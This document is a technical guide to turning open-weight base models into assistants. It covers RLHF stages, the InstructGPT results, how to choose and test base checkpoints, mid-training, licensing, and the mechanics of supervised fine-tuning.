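# Turning Open-Weight Base Models into Assistants with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

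## Base models and the three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. To make an assistant, developers apply it after the model has learned to write from a very large body of text. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released in November 2022. For some years, only the companies that owned the strongest models could use RLHF on them. Several developers now publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, so outsiders with the hardware can use the method too.

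### What a base model does with a question

A language model handles text as a series of tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (its parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, developers run the network over web pages, books and code, and at each position they shift the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step. If x is the prompt, meaning the text that the user supplies, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the continuation, then the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

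p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about Jeb Bush being governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, the rights of plant breeders, and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the Llama model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009.

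Both outputs begin with the right name, so the model had already learned the fact during pretraining. But pretraining had not made it likely to stop after answering, because text on a web page usually continues after a remark about 2006.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from 2020, behaved in much the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it responded with three more writing assignments. When they asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it returned four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behaviour, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. A question can plausibly be followed by an answer or by another question. Users can make an answer more likely with a few-shot prompt,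 which puts some worked examples before the real request. But the model is still trained to predict the next token of a web page, which Ouyang and colleagues note is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### Example answers, comparisons, reinforcement

RLHF builds the better odds into the weights, so that a bare question is enough. It does so in three stages.

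Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to reproduce them token by token. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, except that every text is now a request followed by a suitable reply. The resulting model usually answers requests, but its training showed it one acceptable reply per prompt and not how much worse another reply would have been.

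The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. Developers use many of these preference pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. It would be impractical to pay people to grade every answer the model writes during reinforcement learning, so the reward model grades them instead.

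The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire answer. A program learning a video game makes many moves, each of which changes the situation it faces next, but in the standard form of RLHF, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the score applies to the whole answer.

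The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained too hard to maximize its scores can produce high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from the reference model's.

Before RLHF was used on chatbots, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used it to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They had people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, trained a reward predictor on those choices, and trained the agent on the predictor's scores. Researchers at OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, most notably for summarizing text, and InstructGPT then extended it to almost anything a user might ask.

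### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 in this way and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, the reward model 33,000 prompts with rankings, and the reinforcement learning stage 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into a web page for trying out early versions of InstructGPT. The contractors had to write the first batch themselves because people seldom sent plain instructions to ordinary GPT-3, presumably having learned that it did not follow them. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the customers' requests, while classification and question answering, the usual tasks in academic test sets, made up about 18 per cent.

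In the main test, labellers compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-weight (175B) InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. Preference rose from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then to the SFT model, then to the model after reinforcement learning.

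The training also took far less compute than pretraining. The SFT run for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not merely picked up the tastes of the people who then graded them. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, so the preference for InstructGPT was not mainly due to testing GPT-3 on prompts meant for an instruction-following model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. Fine-tuning on instruction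 data was therefore not enough unless the data resembled what customers asked for.

These figures measure preference, which only partly tracks truth. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and listed some theories. It also hedged on simple questions. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect the reward model picked this up. The training also reduced accuracy somewhat on standard benchmarks.

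GPT-3 was an API-only model, so outsiders could only send prompts to OpenAI's servers and get text back. All of the training described here changes the model's weights, and the reinforcement learning stage also needs the probability of every token the model writes, so only OpenAI could train GPT-3 this way. OpenAI also had its customers' prompts. Someone who downloads a base model today gets the weights and the probabilities, but has to find realistic requests and judgements elsewhere.

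### RLHF among today's training stages

In 2022 these three stages were more or less all of post-training, which means any training after pretraining. Lambert now describes post-training as combining three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as running a unit test on code or comparing an answer to a maths problem with the known one, so it doesn't need a trained model to judge the output.

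Many requests cannot be checked this way. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it; another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and then rest. Both are correct, as far as correctness applies, and a unit test cannot determine which is better. Supervised training could teach the second reply by example, but it trains the model to reproduce a fixed text one token at a time. RLHF compares whole answers and also pushes the model away from the worse ones.

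*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in a controlled experiment. It started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, and kept the same learning algorithm and number of prompts (5,000) throughout. It varied the source of the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either a check of the final answer or a reward model. The table gives results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed rival's on open-ended requests, with a correction for length.

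| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The training set-up barely affects the maths scores but greatly affects the open-ended ones. Training on chat prompts without reference answers did about as well on MATH500 as training on maths, though answer checks kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems. Answer checks alone raised the open-ended scores from 4.3 to about 30 or 35 per cent. Those scores rose well beyond that only when a reward model scored answers to prompts that leave room for better and worse replies. More checkable data does not seem to close the gap,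 since another model trained from the same base on 46 times as many checkable prompts reached only 30.3 per cent.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Yin and colleagues used a second AI judge, the gap between the chat run and the maths run with answer checks shrank from 31 points to 13, though the order stayed the same. The models were also small and answered in a single turn without long reasoning. The evidence that RLHF adds something here looks solid, but it is less clear how much it adds to a large model with a full course of other training.

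*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It describes how a team at Amazon trained an open-weight base model of 106 billion weights in eight stages, starting with SFT on nine million examples, continuing with reinforcement learning on maths, code, instructions and tool use, and ending with RLHF. The last stage still raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended requests with an AI judge, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The assistant released by the base model's own developer scored 60.3 per cent on creative writing, so there was still room to improve. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because they regard a preference score on an open-ended task as the reward most vulnerable to gaming, and wanted to optimize it only briefly.

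Recipes differ on where RLHF belongs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* surveys recipes from InstructGPT onwards. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million example answers, a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) relied more on verifiable rewards and added preference reward models in a final mixed round. NVIDIA changed its order within a single year. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLHF as a separate stage after two stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the first of which used verifiable rewards across many environments. For the successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLHF and verifiable rewards together, then used mainly RLHF to train a separate "alignment teacher" for conversation, alongside other specialists for reasoning, software and vision. Finally, NVIDIA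 merged the specialists by having a student model write answers and training it to move its probabilities at each token towards those of the specialist assigned to that kind of prompt. The alignment teacher was assigned 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30 per cent in the second. Developers of closed models disclose less, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data used in post-training.

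The distinction between these methods is also less clear than it was. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubric rewards as a newer option alongside RLHF and verifiable rewards. An AI judge marks an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and a program combines the marks into one score. This allows reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks without new preference pairs, but it depends heavily on the judge. NVIDIA already trained its alignment teacher with averaged rubric scores. RLHF today also does not always involve new human feedback. Chang and colleagues commissioned no labels of their own and took every reward in their RLHF stage from a reward model that another group had trained and published.

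## Choosing a base model whose weights can be downloaded

Amazon could train Rufus-Air only because another company had published the weights of the model it started from. Few groups could have made such a model themselves. Arcee AI, the American start-up behind *Trinity Large*, says it spent $20 million over six months on four models, the largest with about 400 billion weights, and considers that little compared with what the leading laboratories spend. Groups with less money choose from models that others have released. Their choice determines which kinds of training are possible and how much assistant behavior the model has already learned from someone else's training.

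### What each stage needs from the model

Collecting preferences needs the least: sampled answers, which any API will supply.

Supervised fine-tuning needs gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would alter the probability of the next token in an example answer. A reward model needs gradients too, plus the freedom to rebuild the network, because trainers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. (Which language model they take also influences what the finished reward model favours.)

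Reinforcement learning needs nearly everything at once. The policy writes an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, and the program records the probability π that the policy gave to each token. The reference model assigns its own probability, π_ref, to the same tokens. A common estimate of how far the policy has drifted on this answer is a sum over all positions t from 1 to n:

Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

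The KL penalty is a multiple of the difference between the log-probabilities that the model being trained and a frozen reference model assign to each token, summed over the answer. Updating the model also requires gradients. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, compares the same two models' probabilities. If answers get worse during training, the trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, and the network's internal states can help explain what went wrong.

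| What the trainer needs | Stages that need it | API-only model with its owner's tuning service | Hosted training service for open weights | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Collecting preferences, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of every token | Reinforcement learning, DPO | Only inside the owner's training job | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning, DPO | Only inside the owner's job, with a few settings | Through the service's commands | Yes |
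| Frozen reference model | Reinforcement learning, DPO | In the owner's hands | Until the host retires the model | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Deciding when to stop, diagnosis | Some, for use on the owner's servers | Yes | Yes |
| Internal states | Diagnosis | No | Depends on the service | Yes |

### Tuning services at the end of 2026

An API-only model can still be trained to a limited extent. OpenAI has offered customers three methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer uploads data, and OpenAI runs the job. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists four settings for DPO: the batch size, the number of passes through the data, a multiplier on the learning rate, and beta, which controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. This is enough to adjust a product's tone, but customers can't use a new loss function or inspect the reference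 model's probabilities when something goes wrong.

OpenAI is also closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. In July it shut out organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so if the customer was right, no model is left for reinforcement tuning.

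Google is still adding tuning options for Gemini. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, with saved checkpoints, generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google also offers preference tuning, which uses prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response, as described in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Business customers can tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to a second-hand account from the software vendor Tessl.

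None of the models named for these services is a base model, so customers who train them on preferences are adding to the owner's post-training and cannot remove that post-training or measure its effect. OpenAI sold access to two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but set 28 September 2026 as their shutdown date. Its documentation also uses "base model" for any model that a customer fine-tunes, including finished assistants, so a provider's use of the term is weak evidence that a model has had no post-training.

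Hosted training services rent out hardware and let users choose the training method. The best known is Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, users control the algorithms while Tinker schedules the work and recovers from processor crashes. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that it also manages checkpoints and accepts models as large as Qwen's, with 235 billion weights. In April 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* included 22 models, seven of them base models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta. The company advised customers to choose a base model only for research or if they planned to do all the post-training themselves.

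All seven were due to be retired within months. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* gave the date as 12 June 2026 and suggested two newer Qwen base models as replacements. For someone halfway through a project on Llama 3.1 70B, the suggested replacement was another company's model with half as many weights. After switching, they could reuse their prompts and example answers, but they would need a new reference model, and preference pairs made from the old model's answers would not contain the new model's own mistakes. A trainer who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same model after a hosting service retires it.

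Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in capability by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Both figures are for finished systems, so the gap between published and unpublished base models may be different.

### What a download leaves out

A download contains the weights, the tokenizer, and some configuration files. It usually lacks the pretraining data, the requests from the developer's users, and the human judgements the developer paid for. Even when a company publishes its finished assistant, nobody can use the weights to recover the preference pairs it was trained on.

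The lack of requests is most limiting at the start, when a trainer has no users to supply new ones. The pretraining data is needed later, when training on a narrow set of examples makes the model worse at other things. A standard remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original text back in, but an outsider has to guess at a substitute for that text. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, could fill 20 per cent of a training mix with replay because they work at NVIDIA, which had built the original corpus.

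Fully open releases close part of this gap by publishing data and training code as well as weights. Two current examples are OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. A trainer can search the published corpus for test questions, chat transcripts, or the source of an odd behavior in the model, which isn't possible with a weights-only release. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, searched an earlier OLMo corpus for worked examples of bad reasoning. They found a common mistake about supply and demand and a faulty solution to a Bayesian inference problem, both included to teach students what to avoid.

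The European Open Source AI Index (2026) separately assesses the data and the weights of both the base model and the finished assistant. Its August 2026 edition names base checkpoints for Apertus 70B, OLMo 3 32B, Mistral Large 3, Google's Gemma 3, IBM's Granite 4.0, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and DeepSeek V3.2, among others. It lists the base model as "unspecified" for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a trainer who wants to use those families may have to start from a finished assistant. The label doesn't rule out an available base model, though, because the index also applies it to Qwen, whose base models are listed by name in Tinker's catalogue.

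A published base checkpoint is useful even to people who never train it, because they can compare it with the post-trained version. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the networks' internal states distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers did not. On average, post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′, a measure of discrimination that is zero at chance, by 0.34. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models got wrong. Because the developers of two of the models had published a checkpoint after every stage, Laubrock could trace the change in those models' authorship answers to supervised fine-tuning.

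### How raw a base model is

Most current base models have been trained on more than web pages, although the word "base" suggests otherwise. Towards the end of pretraining, in a phase called mid-training, developers often switch to a smaller and better selection of text, heavy in maths and code and often including questions with answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) collects examples in which this phase took between 2 and 20 per cent of total training.

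In January 2026, Arcee AI released two base checkpoints from one pretraining run. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens, in phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is a copy from the end of the first phase. Arcee AI says most "base" releases include some instruction data, and presents TrueBase as an exception. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so about 13 billion of the roughly 400 billion weights are active for each token.

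TrueBase stands out because it has seen no instruction data and predates the learning-rate anneal, as Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* explains. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers keep it high for most of pretraining, then anneal, or lower, it so that the weights settle. Anyone who builds an assistant on TrueBase has to lower the rate in their own training. The model's context is also only 8,192 tokens, because Arcee extended it to longer texts after this checkpoint.

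TrueBase suits an experiment on what post-training adds. For a trainer who simply wants a good assistant, Trinity-Large-Base looks like the better starting point because it was trained on 7 trillion more tokens. TrueBase's training included no instruction data, but it probably included a good deal of text written by other models. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the whole run, largely by having models rephrase existing material. The two later phases together used only 7 trillion tokens, so some of the synthetic text presumably went into the first phase, which produced TrueBase.

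Does earlier exposure help the later training? Liu and colleagues tested this with small models, from 70 million to 1 billion weights, which they pretrained on 128 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. Partway through, they mixed in specialized data for some models and carried on with plain web text for the others. They then fine-tuned every model on the same four datasets and measured the loss on held-out examples. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, so lower is better. These are results for the largest model:

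| Mid-training data (share of the mix) | Python code | Maths problems (GSM8K) | General instructions (LIMA) | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Maths (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| FLAN instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |

The code mix lowered the loss on code by 0.286, which means that the model gave the correct tokens about a third more probability, on a geometric average. The maths mix also improved results on maths. The instruction mix, FLAN, had almost no effect, and no mix made much difference on LIMA, the dataset closest to what an assistant has to do.

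This evidence is too weak to conclude that instruction data in mid-training is harmless or useless. The FLAN mix was added late and made up a small share of the data, which works out to roughly 2 billion tokens, compared with about 23 billion for code. FLAN had also done poorly on customers' requests in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning.

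Liu and colleagues also offer a reason why a closer starting point should protect what the model already knows. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text and J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning takes K steps of size η from starting weights θ₀. If both losses are smooth and the steps are small enough, the increase in J_P, which is to say the forgetting, has an upper limit:

forgetting ≤ −η Σₖ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

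The inner product in angle brackets measures how far the two gradients agree. When a step that helps the new task hurts the old one, the product is negative and the bound rises. In the second term, J_T* is the lowest loss the fine-tuning data allows, and L_P is a constant that limits how sharply J_P can curve. A model whose loss starts near J_T* has less to learn, so the bound on how much it can forget is lower. The bound assumes an idealized kind of training, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size.

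The best share of code also depended on when it was introduced. A mix with 80 per cent code gave the lowest loss on code when introduced early, but did much worse than 10 per cent when introduced after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens. Switching entirely to code was also worse than keeping general text in the mix. For a model with 160 million weights, the code loss was 2.219 after the full switch and 2.134 with 20 per cent code, which also caused less forgetting. Someone who downloads a finished base model can only add code late, so for a programming assistant it seems safer to pick a base already trained on plenty of code than to add it afterwards.

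NVIDIA now includes assistant-style data in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. Singhal and colleagues trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights, on 500 billion further tokens at this stage. Ten per cent of the mix was records of AI agents at work, formatted with Nemotron's chat template, the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 64.5 per cent with mid-training and 60.7 per cent without it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In an earlier, shorter trial, most of the gain disappeared when they left out the agent records. They capped these records at 10 to 15 per cent because heavy training on such data can reduce what reinforcement learning adds later. A base model that already behaves like an assistant may therefore gain less from reinforcement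 learning.

### Trying out a candidate

Model cards seldom list everything used in mid-training, so it is worth testing the model directly. The simplest test is to give it a question with no chat markers or examples and sample several dozen responses. A model trained only on web text will often stray from the question, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did. A model that answers and then stops has probably been trained on many questions with answers.

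A base model's low scores on raw prompts are weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. Chan and colleagues point out that a base model's training rewards likely continuations, and that a wrong answer can be the likely one. For example, a textbook may print a question, give a mistaken answer and then explain the mistake. A model that reproduces this pattern will give a wrong answer even if it could have given the right one.

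Few-shot prompts help distinguish a missing skill from an unfamiliar format. Given eight worked examples, TrueBase solves 80 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K without any training on instruction data. If a candidate does badly on raw prompts but well on few-shot ones, it mainly lacks the format, which supervised fine-tuning can teach. If it does badly on both, it may lack the skill.

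High scores deserve some suspicion too. TrueBase scores 48 per cent on MATH500 with four examples, while Yin and colleagues measured 72 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about a hundredth of the weights. The two tests may have used different prompts and scoring, but the smaller model's large lead suggests that its training included many solved maths problems.

A base model may not be able to handle prompts in a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) sent the same chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its finished assistant to compare them, but the base model produced gibberish. They switched to raw prompts that began with an instruction to answer the question, and suggested that few-shot prompts in a matching format would have made a cleaner comparison. The base model probably failed because each marker in the chat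 template is a token with its own set of weights, and if the marker hardly ever occurred in pretraining, those weights are still close to their random starting values.

This brief note covers only one small model, and other base models may be able to handle a chat template. NVIDIA's mid-trained checkpoints should, because their template appeared often in their training. If a model responds to the template with gibberish, supervised fine-tuning must teach it the markers from scratch, and its scores on chat-formatted tests before fine-tuning mean very little. If it replies fluently and stops at the right marker, someone has already trained it to take turns.

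With two or three candidates left, the most informative test is a short round of supervised fine-tuning, with the same data and settings for each. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA first tried measures that needed no fine-tuning, such as how well the base models predicted unseen code, but these did not track results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions. Short fine-tuning runs did better, but imperfectly. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, the gain from mid-training was 8.2 points after the short run and 3.7 after the full one. On Terminal-Bench, a noisier test of command-line work, mid-training led to a 2-point loss after the short run and a similar gain after the full one. Short runs can identify a clearly better base model, but a difference of a point or two between candidates is too small to decide between them. NVIDIA's short run also used 33 billion tokens, far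 more than most trainers can afford, and a smaller trial will be noisier.

### Licences for weights and for generated answers

Downloadable weights still come with licence conditions. Arcee released TrueBase under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the notices and state what they changed. The licence sets no rules for naming derived models or using model output.

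Some developers write their own licence terms, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama 3.1 must also put "Llama" at the start of its name. Terms can change between versions of the same model family. The Llama 3 licence, published three months earlier, banned the use of its output to improve other language models, but the Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban. A team choosing a model therefore needs to read the licence that accompanies the exact checkpoint on the day of the download.

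Many trainers have a stronger model write their example answers or judge their preference pairs, and the terms on that model's output then apply in addition to the base model's license. Meta's naming rule covers models trained on Llama 3.1's output, so an assistant built on an Apache-licensed base could fall under it through its training data alone. Companies that sell access to closed models have commonly forbidden customers to use the output to develop competing models, which could well include an assistant. How far courts would enforce such clauses is unclear. Trainers can easily record which model generated each example, on what date and under which terms, but this information is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

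### A short checklist

- Confirm that the developer has published a base checkpoint, and that the file is the base model and not the assistant of the same name.
- Check that the hardware can hold the policy, the reference model and the reward model during reinforcement learning, as well as the base model on its own.
- Read what the developer discloses about mid-training, and look for code or maths if the assistant will need them.
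- Prefer a fully open model if the project depends on replay, on searching the training data or on explaining where a behaviour came from.
- Run the same questions as raw prompts, few-shot prompts and chat-formatted prompts, and keep the outputs for comparison after training.
- Fine-tune the last two or three candidates briefly on identical data.
- Save a copy of the weights, the tokenizer and the licence, along with the terms of every model whose output will enter the training data.

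## Supervised fine-tuning on example answers

Any base model has to learn where a user's message ends, where its own answer begins and when to stop. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches this by example, and most of the effort goes into choosing and formatting the examples. Researchers disagree about how many examples are needed, and since 2025 several groups have tried skipping SFT.

### The chat template

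Software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: system (background instructions from whoever runs the assistant), user or assistant. The chat template turns this list into one sequence of tokens. It puts a marker before each message to show the role and another after it to end the turn. With most open-weight models, the template is a short piece of code that comes with the tokenizer. To generate a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, lets the model continue from there, and stops when the model produces the end-of-turn marker.

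The choice of template seems to matter only a little. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's recipe for its Tülu 3 assistants, compares five templates on an early version of the training data, with average benchmark scores ranging from 51.6 to 53.0. The team did not use the highest-scoring template because it would have complicated later stages. Inconsistency is more dangerous, and Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* that even a minor mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training. Assistants that use tools need further markers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added dedicated tokens for tool calls to one of their models because early trials suggested that this worked better than writing the tags as ordinary text.

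Some base models have marker tokens that pretraining never used, and others need new ones. Each marker has a row of numbers in the input embedding table and usually another in the output layer, used to score it as a possible next token. If the output row is random, a new marker can immediately get almost all the probability. The network exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities, so this happens when the marker scores near zero and ordinary tokens score far below zero.

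A common remedy is to set each new row to the average of the existing rows. The marker's score z̄ is then the average of the scores z₁ to z_V of the V existing tokens, and because the exponential function is convex,

exp(z̄) ≤ (1/V) Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A single new marker therefore starts with a probability of at most 1/(V + 1), which is negligible for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Fine-tuning then raises this probability where the marker belongs. Trainers who freeze most of the weights to save memory have to leave these rows trainable.

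Developers can also end turns with the end-of-text token that the base model has already learned. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with very few examples, used a new token instead because the old one might carry other meanings from pretraining.

### Computing the loss on the assistant's tokens

In pretraining, every token counts towards the loss. In SFT, trainers normally count only the tokens that the assistant should write, since the model has no need to practise composing users' questions. Let s₁ to s_T be the tokens of a conversation after templating, and let the mask mₜ be 1 if the assistant should write token t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

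L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log π_θ(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

where π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to a token. The model still reads the tokens with mask 0, because they are part of the context for later ones, but it gets no training in predicting them.

Lambert describes two conventions for longer conversations. One trains the model on every assistant turn, and the other only on the last. The table shows both for a conversation with two short questions.

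| Piece of the sequence | Mask, every assistant turn | Mask, last turn only |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | 0 | 0 |
| "Capital of Kenya?" and end-of-turn marker | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 | 0 |
| "Nairobi." | 1 | 0 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | 0 | 0 |
| "And of Ghana?" and end-of-turn marker | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 | 0 |
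| "Accra." | 1 | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 1 |

The marker that opens the assistant's turn gets a 0 in the loss mask because the program always supplies it. The model does have to learn when to stop, so the marker that ends the turn needs a 1. Training programs pad short examples to match longer ones, often with the end-of-text token. If that token also ends the assistant's answers, code that masks every padding token will mask the real endings too, and the finished model may keep writing after its answer is complete.

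Averaging the loss can also give tokens unequal weight. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. Dividing the total loss by 1,010 gives every token the same weight. But if both answers don't fit in memory together, the program may average the loss for each one separately and then average the two results. Each token of the short answer then counts a hundred times as much as each token of the long one. The Tülu 3 team traced a gap between their scores and those from other software largely to this problem in a widely used library. They switched to summing the losses and adjusted the learning rate to match.

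### Learning rate and epochs

Lambert puts the usual learning rate for SFT at a tenth to a hundredth of the pretraining rate, since the weights are already good and the examples cover a narrower range of text. The number of epochs, or passes through the data, depends on how much data there is.

| Model | Examples | Epochs | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 15, keeping a checkpoint from the 5th to the 10th | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
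| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 939,344 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 2 | 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

OLMo 3's learning rate is higher partly because its software packs several examples into each training sequence. Each step then averages over more tokens, which makes the gradient less noisy and allows larger steps.

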